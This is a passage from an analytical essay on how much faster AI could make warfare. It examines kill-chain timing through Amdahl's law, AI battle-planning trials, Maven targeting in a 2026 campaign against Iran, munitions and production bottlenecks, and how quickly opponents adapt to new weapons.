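Parity with people might mean that both are near the limit of what anyone can predict, or that AI is about to overtake people. The change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from chance, which would fit a limit, but two seasons are too few to show one. Some evidence also suggests that more capability still helps. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eight models each competed in a standard version and a version that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher in every pair. Adding more forecasters didn't have the same effect. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

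The contests are also easier than forecasting a war, where an enemy general hides the relevant facts and may change the plan after learning what the other side expects. Tesla publishes its delivery figures and does not change its deliveries to defeat a forecast. AI that matches the best forecasters on public questions would still help a government judge, for instance, whether an ally's parliament will approve an arms shipment, but it may not predict the enemy's next attack as well.

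### Acting without a long forecast

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), an article about the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, argues that machines cannot predict outcomes in war and so cannot control them. But control often requires much less prediction than that. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the parts of the board where the ball bounces chaotically. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores points and brings it back, so they have to predict only one shot at a time.

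The same applies to the enemy column whose predicted position becomes ten times less accurate each day. If a drone measures its position to within 10 m every morning, the error grows to 100 m by the next morning and then falls back to 10 m. After a month Blue still knows where the column is to within 100 m, although no forecast from the first day would have stayed useful beyond the third. More frequent measurements would reduce the error. Better AI can help by working out which measurement would be most useful, sending the drone to take it and acting on the result before it goes out of date.

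AI can also help make a prediction unnecessary. If Blue destroys the only bridge on the northern road, Red's convoys have to go south, and Blue no longer has to guess their route. Blue can also look instead of predicting, as the United States did when it sent a reconnaissance plane over Cuba.

These methods get round much of the limit on prediction, but they depend on more than intelligence. The drone has to survive and get its signal through Red's jamming, and Blue needs a weapon close enough to use the information. The officials who argued about U-2 flights in 1962 knew that photographs would be useful, but disagreed about whether they were worth the risk. Red can also watch, correct and move, so Blue's information is most useful if Blue can act on it before Red changes position again.

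## Where does faster planning stop helping?

Blue can strike a moving enemy sooner if its staff plans faster, but planning is only part of the work. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) lists the six steps of the US Air Force's kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to checking the damage: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Better AI can shorten the steps that are mostly thinking, but other steps are mostly waiting for an aircraft to arrive.

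Suppose Blue wants to destroy a missile launcher with a jet from a nearby base, and the whole chain takes 60 minutes.

| Step | Thinking and approval | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the launcher | 5 minutes to identify it | 3 minutes to bring a drone over it |
| Target: plan the strike | 19 minutes | none |
| Target: approve the plan | 10 minutes | none |
| Engage | none | 18 minutes to fly there |
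| Assess the damage | 1 minute to read the images | 4 minutes for the drone to get a clear view |
| Total | 35 minutes | 25 minutes |

Ground crews also have to refuel, rearm and perhaps repair the jet, but that delays the next strike rather than this one.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer, pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. Engineers now call this Amdahl's law, and it applies to any series of steps. If a step takes up a share p of the total and becomes s times as fast, then

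speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Planning takes 19 of the 60 minutes. If software cuts that to one minute, the chain takes 42 minutes and runs 1.43 times as fast. Instant planning would shorten the chain to 41 minutes, making it 1.46 times as fast. Even a superintelligence could not speed it up further by saving planning time alone, though it might choose a safer route or a more suitable weapon.

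A modest time saving can still decide whether a strike succeeds. Damage assessment takes up the last five minutes of the chain, so the jet strikes after 55 minutes if people plan the attack and after 37 if software plans it in one minute. If the launcher drives away after 50 minutes, the jet destroys it only if software planned the attack. But instant planning would bring the strike forward from 37 minutes to 36, which helps only if the launcher leaves in that one minute.

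The benefit also depends on how far away the weapon is. During the 2026 war with Iran, some American bombers flew round trips of more than 30 hours from the United States, General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said in remarks reported by LatestLY. The table varies only the flight time in the example, with an assumed 15 hours for such a bomber to reach its target.

| Weapon | Whole chain | Speed-up with one-minute planning | Speed-up with instant planning |
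|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone 3 minutes away | 45 minutes | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Jet 18 minutes away | 60 minutes | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Bomber 15 hours away | 15 hours 42 minutes | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Caine also said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran emerged during the fighting. Aircraft were probably already near many of them, so fast planning would have helped most with these targets.

### The trials at Nellis

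The 19 minutes in the example come from a trial that the US Air Force's Nellis base ran in Las Vegas in 2025. It was the third in a series called DASH, in which AI tools and military staff work on the same planning problems.

In the second trial, the staff produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the AI was about 400 times faster, but that some of its plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's.

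Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute checking each option would need about five hours for one problem. At that rate, producing more plans is of little use unless software can also reject the bad ones.

The third trial also found a large difference in quality. Seven teams tested tools with American, British and Canadian operators in a simulated battle. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools planned in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

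Better plans also save time. If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan, finding a viable one takes about ten minutes on average when 48% are viable and about five when 97% are.

The conditions favoured the software, though. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, point out that the 97% result came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets, standardised the data format and translated the written material before the software received the problem. If that preparation took 15 minutes for every new target, the chain in the example would take 57 minutes instead of 42. The trial also lasted only two weeks, and people added events such as airfield closures by hand because the simulation couldn't fully represent weather.

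Viability is also a fairly low standard. Richards and Arrington explain that a plan is viable, roughly, if it could work with the available fuel and forces, so a viable plan may still be a poor one. One operator described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. The organisers saw no hallucinations, but planning software made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests (Breaking Defense, 2026).

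Corbett (2026) writes in *AGAMOTTO* that current command systems don't let commanders simulate different plans during a live operation, and that an Army research project to add this capability is ongoing.

### How many targets did US forces strike in Iran?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war with Iran, said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The main tool was the Maven Smart System.

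Much of Maven's benefit comes from bringing data together. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven replaced eight or nine systems, and that people used to move information between them by hand. A user can now select a target that software has spotted, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

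Drew Cukor, the founding director of the programme that produced Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. By Amdahl's law, instant analysis would have made the whole job only 1.03 times as fast, while instant data collection would have made it 33 times as fast. Much of that larger improvement requires software that can exchange data rather than highly intelligent AI.

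In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Steckler cites an intelligence official's estimate that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

US forces struck an average of around 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the Iran campaign, according to Arquilla, far fewer than the military ambition of 1,000 an hour. At 1,000 an hour, they would have struck all the targets of the 38-day campaign in 13 hours.

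Arquilla's average can be checked against totals from CENTCOM, the US command that ran the campaign. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets by 6 April. Earlier CENTCOM totals appear in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* and two other fact sheets.

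| Days since the start | Targets struck | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | Bloomberg |
| 2 | more than 1,250 | 625 | WDEF |
| 10 | more than 5,000 | 500 | Mobility Engineering Technology |
| 13 | about 6,000 | 460 | CENTCOM |
| 29 | more than 11,000 | 380 | CENTCOM |
| 38 | more than 13,000 | 340 | CENTCOM |

Arquilla's figure of 500 targets a day is right for the first ten days but too high for the campaign as a whole. Arquilla calculates that this pace leaves just under three minutes to consider each target, but that assumes one officer considers them all in turn. If 50 teams shared the work, each would have more than two hours per target. We therefore can't judge from the daily total how carefully people checked each strike, although the Minab school strike suggests that some checks failed.

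If the military could process 5,000 targets a day but struck only about 500, something other than targeting software probably limited the number of strikes. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, or about one per target. Not every flight dropped bombs, and missiles launched from ships and the ground hit some targets, but striking many more targets would probably have taken many more flights.

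Suppose a staff can process 100 targets a day and its aircraft can strike 500. Software that lets the staff process 1,000 raises the number of strikes from 100 to 500. Better software that lets it process 5,000 adds no strikes, because the aircraft are already at their limit. Gains here stop completely once the staff can process 500 targets a day, whereas in the kill-chain example each minute saved still makes the chain slightly faster.

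The accounts of the first day fit this pattern. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in 24 hours as ten times what was possible before Maven, which matches the estimate for processing targets. But Cooper called the attack itself nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which US forces carried out without Maven. The comparison is rough because the two wars involved different forces and targets.

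The falling daily average in Iran doesn't prove that US forces had reached a limit. They may have run out of valuable targets or wanted to save munitions.

### Waiting for approval

In the example, approval takes ten minutes, but real delays vary widely. According to Steckler, pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An hour's wait would lengthen the example's chain to 110 minutes. Cutting planning to one minute would then make the chain 1.2 times as fast, while cutting the wait to five minutes would make it twice as fast.

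Governments accept some of this delay to protect civilians and keep a person responsible for each strike. A Pentagon directive in force in August 2026 required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Steckler considers deliberately loose. Annett and Giordano argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that asking a person to approve or veto each strike brings in human judgment far too late. Commanders could remove the wait from individual strikes by setting firm limits before a mission, but they would have to foresee the situations in which a strike would be wrong.

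Some approvals also must pass through several levels of command. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) observes that the usual models of military decision-making describe a single decision-maker. They leave out the limits of that person's authority and the exchanges between levels, so they can overstate how useful a faster decision is.

### Central or local command?

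An army can avoid some of these exchanges through mission command, in which senior commanders set the goal and local units decide how to achieve it. Burdette and the other RAND researchers who gave the jets-and-drones example still favour this approach, even though one AI program at headquarters could direct thousands of units at once. According to ScienceBlog, their reason is that local units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI makes both more capable without removing that difference.

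For example, a platoon may discover that a bridge has collapsed. If its message takes ten minutes to reach headquarters, even a superhuman planner there will keep sending trucks towards the bridge until then, while an ordinary sergeant on the spot can turn them round at once. But headquarters may know that another unit urgently needs the alternative road. The argument for local decisions is weaker if messages always arrive quickly, but an enemy will try to jam them.

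War on the Rocks warns that the US military's reliance on AI models run from distant data centres centralises decisions and leaves units without help when they lose contact. A modest program on a platoon's own computer may be more useful than a far better one the platoon can't reach. Large headquarters are also easy to hit. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes a US general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts".

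AI could make headquarters smaller and easier to hide. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* finds that smaller staffs with AI generate better options faster than large traditional ones. Richards and Arrington agree that staffs could shrink, but warn that a small one may not cope if it loses a network link or an experienced officer during a crisis. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it, so an army that cuts too many people may lose judgment it still needs.

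Political leaders may also prefer slower command. RAND (2026) concludes from Chinese military writings that some researchers in China's army favour mission command because it would speed up decisions. It also concludes that mission command conflicts with the government's wish for central political control, so it expects China to adopt the approach unevenly and incompletely. Better AI at headquarters would not resolve that conflict, and it might encourage leaders to keep more decisions for themselves.

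### Why armed forces adopt AI slowly

Planning software doesn't help soldiers until they have it and know how to use it. Steckler groups the barriers to adoption in the US military under technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight.

The US Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones illustrates the cultural barrier. In Iraq in 2006, a commander found that pairing attack helicopters with drones raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later tried to make this standard practice using the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025. Steckler, who served in a squadron that used Shadows, blames a culture that rewarded persistence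 and reports of success.

Even finished software may go unused. In 2024, during fighting against the Houthi movement in Yemen, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. That may have been sensible, because installing new software in the middle of a battle is risky when the captain doesn't know how it fails.

In January 2026, the Pentagon published a strategy that requires the military to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects. They also argue that it removed rules without building enough capacity to test the models. Soldiers may avoid a hastily tested system if they don't trust it.

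A serious war removes many of these barriers. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and has cut this to as little as two weeks. But some delays persist despite the urgency. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16s, but the first aircraft didn't arrive until August 2024, and pilots then needed several more months before they could fly them consistently.

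Slow adoption delays the benefit of better AI but doesn't limit it permanently. Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every year. An army that takes three years to adopt new software uses AI an eighth as capable as the best available, while one that takes a year uses AI half as capable. The faster army's AI is therefore four times as capable as the slower army's. If the slower army's country has a one-year lead in developing AI, the faster army's AI is still twice as capable. Adopting AI faster than a rival may therefore be worth more than a small lead in developing it.

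### Which delays would autonomy leave?

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) argues that AGI could make war too fast for human thought. Commanders would state their intent beforehand, and machines would do the rest. This is the best reply to the claim that people will always slow AI down, because delegating in this way would remove the time spent on approval as well as planning.

In the example, software that identified the launcher, planned and approved the strike and read the images instantly would save all 35 minutes of thinking and approval. The chain would take 25 minutes instead of 60, making it 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.46 times with instant planning alone. The drone and the jet need the remaining 25 minutes to move. Smarter software can't shorten that time unless it changes where the aircraft are or how fast they fly.

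Suppose Blue replaces the jet with an armed drone three minutes from the launcher. If people do all the thinking, the chain takes 45 minutes. With instant thinking and approval, it takes ten. Autonomy makes the drone's chain 4.5 times as fast, compared with 2.4 times for the jet's. Fast decisions are more valuable when weapons are closer to their targets, so the point at which faster thinking stops helping changes as the rest of the force improves.

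Thinking wouldn't be instant in practice, because it needs computing power. During the war with Iran, peak daily use of generative AI in Maven rose about 45-fold, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, and the Pentagon's AI chief worried that computing capacity might not keep up. Computing power is even more limited on small drones, which can carry only small computers and batteries. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models that run on such devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and that models capable of more complex reasoning are still far too slow for combat. A drone could send its images to a data centre instead, but the enemy could jam the link.

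Keeping an armed drone within three minutes of every likely target also takes many drones, and people or machines to launch, recharge and repair them. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch medium and large drones are scarce and break after about 20 launches. An autonomous force that attacks several times as often will wear out its equipment sooner, and can keep up that pace only while it can replace what it uses.

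## How tightly do weapons stocks and factories limit AI?

In the war with Iran, US forces could process targets much faster than they could strike them, and aircraft probably limited the rate of strikes. In a longer war, or against a stronger enemy, missiles may run short first, and identifying more targets would then be of little use.

Suppose Blue receives 100 missiles a week and needs two on average to destroy a target, because half of them miss or hit decoys.

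| Blue's software | Targets found per week | Missiles per target destroyed | Targets destroyed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Finds twice as many targets | 80 | 2 | 50 |
| Finds 20 times as many | 800 | 2 | 50 |
| Finds 20 times as many and wastes no missiles | 800 | 1 | 100 |

Once Blue finds 50 targets a week, finding more doesn't raise the number it destroys. Software that prevents waste doubles the number destroyed but can't raise it further, because each missile in this example can destroy at most one target.

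Blue can still gain by choosing its targets better. With 100 missiles and 800 targets, it can hit the 100 that matter most, and one bridge that carries a division's fuel may be worth more than 50 trucks. The military value of its strikes can therefore keep rising after the number of targets destroyed levels off.

### What the campaign against Iran used up

The most detailed public estimates of American missile stocks come from Mark Cancian and Chris Park at CSIS. The inventories are secret, so Cancian and Park estimate them from budget documents and reports of missiles fired. J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) summarises their latest update, which came out on 10 November and covers the 39-day campaign and the fighting since.

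The table combines that update with CSIS recovery dates from Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026). The pre-war stocks are estimates from Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) and Small Wars Journal.

| Missile | Job | Stock before the war | Used | Back to pre-war stock |
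|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | stops missiles and aircraft | about 2,330 | about two-thirds | mid-2029 |
| THAAD | stops ballistic missiles at high altitude | about 450 | about half | mid to late 2029 |
| Tomahawk | strikes land targets from ships and submarines | about 3,000 | about a third | late 2030 to early 2031 |
| Precision Strike Missile | strikes ground targets from a truck | about 90 | 40 to 70 missiles by April | late 2026 |

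These numbers are uncertain. In April, Cancian and Park estimated that US forces had started with about 360 THAAD interceptors and fired 190 to 290 of them. By late July, they estimated that about 450 had been available at the start and about 250 remained. Axios cites an August Reuters report that US forces had used virtually their whole supply of Precision Strike Missiles.

Still, such errors are too small to explain the gap between use and production. US forces fired about 1,000 Tomahawks in 39 days, which is more than five years of output for American factories at their recent rate of fewer than 200 a year.

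How quickly a stock recovers depends mostly on what the military ordered years ago. Over the past decade, the Air Force has bought an average of nearly 500 JASSMs (air-launched cruise missiles) a year. It fired more than 1,100 of them but will probably have replaced them by mid-2027. Tomahawk orders averaged only 86 a year. Cancian and Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, calculate that restoring the Tomahawk stock will take existing orders plus the 785 missiles the Navy requested for 2027. If Congress funds those 785, they would start to arrive in March 2030.

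*Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a report to Congress by the DoD Inspector General, puts the cost of the war up to 29 June at $33.4 billion. Munitions account for $22.3 billion of that, or two-thirds, and lost equipment for another $3.7 billion. The total excludes repairs to damaged bases.

Yet US forces never ran short of ways to bomb Iran. Once they had destroyed much of the country's air defences, they switched to short-range weapons, as CSIS's *Last Rounds?* describes. A guided bomb that costs less than $100,000 delivers the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM, but the aircraft has to fly much closer to the target. China's air defences would keep American aircraft at a distance for much longer, so a war with China would use far more of the scarce missiles. AI that helped to find and destroy air defences sooner would relieve the shortage even if no more missiles were built, because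 aircraft could switch to cheap bombs earlier.

Interceptors have no such substitute. A short-range bomb can replace a Tomahawk in some conditions, but nothing cheap stops a ballistic missile.

### Did a lack of interceptors stop an attack?

In late July, President Trump decided against a major new attack on Iran. US officials told The New York Times that Trump feared a long war would use up the interceptors, according to The Jerusalem Post. Discussions had focused on this risk since an Iranian missile got through American defences and killed three soldiers in Jordan. General Caine reportedly said that the US could return to full-scale war, but that doing so would leave its forces in the Middle East with very few missiles.

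A few days later, Trump said he had ordered and then called off "the biggest attack since World War II". A source told The Washington Post that shortages were part of the reason for the recent restraint (*Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The administration rejects this account. Trump denied that shortages had anything to do with the July pause, according to a PBS programme on PBA's website. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he said Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had urged him to hold off. In September he wrote that the country had "virtually unlimited" medium- and high-grade ammunition. The White House press secretary called the story of an argument with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the shortages "100% fake news", and a Pentagon spokesman called the claims about depleted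 stocks fictional.

The evidence is clearly against the denials that stocks are short. Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's own inspector general found "strategic inventory shortfalls" and bottlenecks in resupply. It is much less certain why Trump called off the attacks, because the claim about interceptors rests on anonymous officials. The Jerusalem Post reported that interceptors were only one of several concerns for Caine, and Trump may well have had several reasons too.

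Cancian and Park have consistently said that the United States has enough munitions to keep fighting Iran. If a shortage did stop an attack, it was probably because the missiles might be needed elsewhere. If a government has 830 interceptors and wants to keep 600 for a possible war with China, it has only 230 to use against Iran and may have to stop fighting long before it runs out.

### How far software can stretch a stock

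Better AI can make an existing stock of interceptors last longer. Suppose a defender has 830 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of stopping an incoming missile, and fires two at every missile. Both fail only 4% of the time (20% × 20%), and the stock is enough for 415 missiles.

If the software can tell quickly whether the first interceptor has hit, the defender can fire the second only if the first misses. That happens one time in five, so each incoming missile takes 1.2 interceptors on average. The success rate is still 96%, but the stock now lasts for about 690 missiles. If the software can also identify the 30% of missiles that will land in empty desert, the defender can ignore those, and the stock lasts for about 990.

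If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, it would need about 1,150 more to do as well without the software. The United States receives roughly half of the 650 Patriot interceptors that the factory makes each year, so delivering the extra 1,150 would take about three and a half years.

This saving also has a limit. Even if every interceptor hit, 830 interceptors could stop only 830 threatening missiles. If 30% of the incoming missiles were harmless, that would cover a raid of about 1,190, only a fifth more than the 990. There may be no time for a second shot at a fast missile, and a wrong prediction about where one will land could kill people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that US forces have already started to consider where an incoming missile is likely to land when deciding whether to fire. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park expected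 shortages to force more risks of this kind.

### Cheap drones

Simple weapons are much easier to produce in quantity. Ukraine, for example, has produced up to 200,000 first-person-view drones a month. Ukraine's military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month in 2025. Shaheds are larger and can fly more than 1,000 kilometres. At that rate, Russia's output of Shaheds in a year was more than ten times the whole pre-war American stock of Tomahawks.

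The two weapons are not equivalent. The United States has copied the Shahed as LUCAS, a $35,000 drone with a range of about 500 miles and a 40-pound warhead. It takes 25 of these drones to carry as much explosive as one JASSM. Together they cost $875,000, a third of the missile's price. They could destroy 25 parked trucks, but 25 small explosions won't break into a bunker that a 1,000-pound warhead can penetrate. Because the drones are slow, many may also never arrive.

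Targeting matters again when drones are this plentiful. If Ukraine has 200,000 small drones a month and 30% of them hit something useful, it gets 60,000 hits. Raising the share to 60% would add another 60,000, as many as doubling drone production would. For a stock of 50 missiles, the same improvement would add 15 hits. An army with many cheap weapons therefore has more use for good software on each weapon and for software that finds targets.

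Cheap weapons can run short too. US forces had too few LUCAS drones to match the size of Iran's salvos. They also had too few cheap interceptors to stop Iran's drones, so they sometimes fired air-to-air missiles that cost about $1 million each.

### The slowest stage

A factory can't finish weapons faster than its slowest supplier delivers parts. If a country can make 100,000 steel shell bodies, 80,000 fuzes and enough propellant for 40,000 shells each month, it can finish only 40,000 shells. Using AI to double the output of shell bodies wouldn't add any finished shells, but using it to raise propellant output by half would add 20,000 a month.

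*Russia's munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer* (2026) applies this reasoning to Russia, whose production and imports together have to keep up with what its army fires, though stocks can cover a gap for a while. One likely slow stage is propellant, which needs nitrocellulose. Russia has partly imported both nitrocellulose and the cotton pulp used to make it.

Heavy gun barrels are another bottleneck. In 2024 The Economist reported that only two Russian factories had the Austrian forging machines needed to make them, and that each could produce about 100 barrels a year, when the army needed thousands. These figures may be out of date, because Russia has had two years to find other machines or suppliers. Money alone could not have fixed the problem quickly, because Russia did not make the machines itself.

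The United States has similar problems. It aimed to make 100,000 artillery shells a month by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was making about 36,000. Vandiver (2026) reports that the main cause was a $469 million plant in Texas that had not produced any shells that met the Army's specifications.

Slow stages of weapons production are also good targets. Ukraine has few long-range weapons compared with the number of Russian factories, and destroying a plant that makes shell bodies achieves little if propellant limits output. AI that worked out which plant was the bottleneck could make a small number of missiles much more valuable. The data would be hard to get, though, because Russia hides its production figures and can repair a plant or move the work elsewhere.

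### Could AI speed up missile production?

Cancian and Park write that the American problem is now time rather than money. They expect the JASSM missiles in the 2027 budget to take 53 months to deliver: six to sign a contract, 36 more until the first delivery, and another 11 for the rest. If AI made the contracting instant, the process would still take 47 months, which is only 1.13 times as fast.

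AI could save more time in the 36 months in the middle, before the first missiles in an order are delivered. That wait used to be about 24 months, and it grew because orders exceeded manufacturers' capacity. AI could help managers find the slowest stage of production, predict which machine will fail, or qualify a second supplier sooner. If that brought the wait back to 24 months, it would save 12 months, twice as much as eliminating the paperwork.

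The Pentagon is already trying to expand capacity. It has signed agreements to triple Patriot production and quadruple THAAD production (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*). Lockheed Martin plans to go from 96 THAAD interceptors a year to 400. Cancian and Park expect such agreements to raise deliveries over five to seven years. If the THAAD increase takes that long, capacity will double roughly every two and a half to three and a half years.

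Designing weapons that are easier to make might help more than speeding up factories. Engineers usually design a missile for performance and then look for ways to produce it. An AI with data on what every supplier can make might design an interceptor that avoids the scarcest parts, with some loss of range or accuracy. LUCAS, for example, is a much simpler weapon that can do part of an expensive one's job.

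Engineers still have to test a new design physically by firing it, finding out why some shots fail, and checking that it survives heat, vibration and years in storage. Good simulations can reduce the number of test flights, but a simulation trained on old missiles may not accurately predict how a new kind of motor behaves. The Army received its first Precision Strike Missiles in 2023 but approved full production only in July 2025.

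### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could remove the limit on production entirely. Today factories need people, and the number of people grows slowly. If robots could do all the work of making robots, including building the factories and power stations, the workforce could grow as fast as factories could produce more robots.

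Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, and they think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers. They estimate that, with present-day physical technology, robots and their factories could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Eventually, machines built on a microscopic scale might copy themselves in days or weeks.

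If output doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Small differences in the doubling time soon lead to very large differences in output.

| Doubling time | Output after five years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth a year, roughly the world economy today) | 1.2 times |
| 3 years (close to the plan for THAAD) | 3.2 times |
| 1 year (robot factories, in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate) | 32 times |
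| 3 months | about a million times |

The plan for THAAD makes a doubling time of one year seem less strange, since ordinary companies already hope to double a complex product's output about every three years. But a single industry can grow by taking engineers, steel and electricity from other industries, while an entire economy has to produce its own inputs.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doublings to get faster, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each one after that takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which multiply output by about 1,000, then take four and a half years instead of ten. On paper, the time needed for any number of doublings never exceeds five years:

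1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Physical limits would slow the process before then, but a small head start could still become a large one. If two countries' industries both double every year and one starts a year earlier, the leader stays twice as large as the follower. If their doublings speed up in the way just described, the leader is 2.4 times as large two years after its own start, 3.5 times after three years and 8.6 times after four.

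The most serious objection is that a robot industry has to make everything it needs. If robots can produce 95% of their own parts but each need a chip that only one foreign company makes, and it can supply only a million a year, output can't exceed a million robots a year, however quickly production of the other parts grows. Machine tools are a likely bottleneck, because only a few firms make the most precise ones, and making them requires other precise machines. AI could design a substitute or help build a chip factory, but each missing part takes time to replace.

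Materials raise a similar problem. Robots could work in mines day and night, but someone has to find the ore, get permission to dig, and build a refinery. Recycling scrap and switching to more common metals would help early on, when the robot industry is still small compared with the rest of the economy.

Energy limits how fast industry can grow, and we can estimate that limit. A solar panel takes roughly a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. If a solar industry spent all its electricity on making more panels, it would double about every eight months. It could grow faster at first by drawing on existing power stations, and better panels would shorten the doubling time. Present-day solar power is therefore compatible with a doubling time of a year, but not of a few weeks.

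These objections affect the later stages more than the first. A tenfold increase in output would already make missile stocks much faster to replenish, and AI that directs human workers doesn't require robots that can make everything. But little direct evidence supports the tenfold estimate, and the Texas shell plant shows that even a well-funded factory for an old and simple product can fail.

The length of the war also matters. In 39 days, an industry that doubles every year grows by less than 8%, so such growth would hardly have helped the United States during the campaign against Iran. To benefit in a short war, a government would have to expand its factories beforehand, and its rivals might notice the new mines, power stations and robot plants in time to respond.

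## How quickly do opponents cancel an advantage?

A new weapon gives an advantage only until rivals find a response that works. They can copy the weapon or counter it, for example by jamming a drone's radio link. They can also avoid the kind of fight in which it matters, such as by moving trucks only at night or in fog.

A good counter makes a weapon less useful to everyone who has it. Copying the weapon removes only the lead and leaves the weapon as useful as before. Opponents who avoid the weapon usually give up something, such as speed or supplies, so it can affect a battle without hitting anything.

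### A model of the adaptation cycle

The adaptation cycle is the time from a new weapon or tactic to an effective countermeasure. Suppose Blue fields innovations at regular intervals and Red cancels each one after a fixed time. Up to a maximum of 100%,

share of the time Blue has an edge = Red's response time / Blue's interval between innovations

| Blue innovates every | Red cancels each innovation after | Blue has an edge |
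|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 50% of the time |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 25% of the time |
| 3 months | 3 months | all the time |
| 1 month | 3 months | all the time |

The formula does not include how advanced the weapons are. If both sides' drones become ten times better but the response time and the interval stay the same, Blue has an edge as often as before. In a long war, the relative speed of adaptation can therefore matter more than the level either side has reached. Adapting faster still helps Blue once it always has an edge. In the last row, Blue always has three innovations that Red has not yet cancelled.

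The model leaves out the time Blue needs to equip its army. Suppose Blue takes two months to supply everyone with a new weapon, and Red starts work on a counter as soon as it sees the first one. If Red responds in three months, Blue's whole army has an effective new weapon for only one month in six. Blue might do better to keep new weapons secret until it has enough of them.

The length of the war matters too. The 2026 campaign against Iran lasted 39 days. Against an enemy that needs three months to respond, a surprise introduced on the first day would have worked for the whole campaign, and the size of the advantage would have mattered more than the speed of later improvements.

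### Jammers and optical fibre in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best recent evidence on how quickly opponents adapt to each other. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023, small first-person-view drones' radio links mainly used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, so a jammer could concentrate on those. By 2025, drones used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jammers along the front could not cover them all. Many drones also switched to digital video links that hop between frequencies.

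Jamming still worked some of the time against Ukraine's small drones. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that jamming the control link had not disabled the fleet, but that the video link remained a serious weakness because pilots need the picture to steer.

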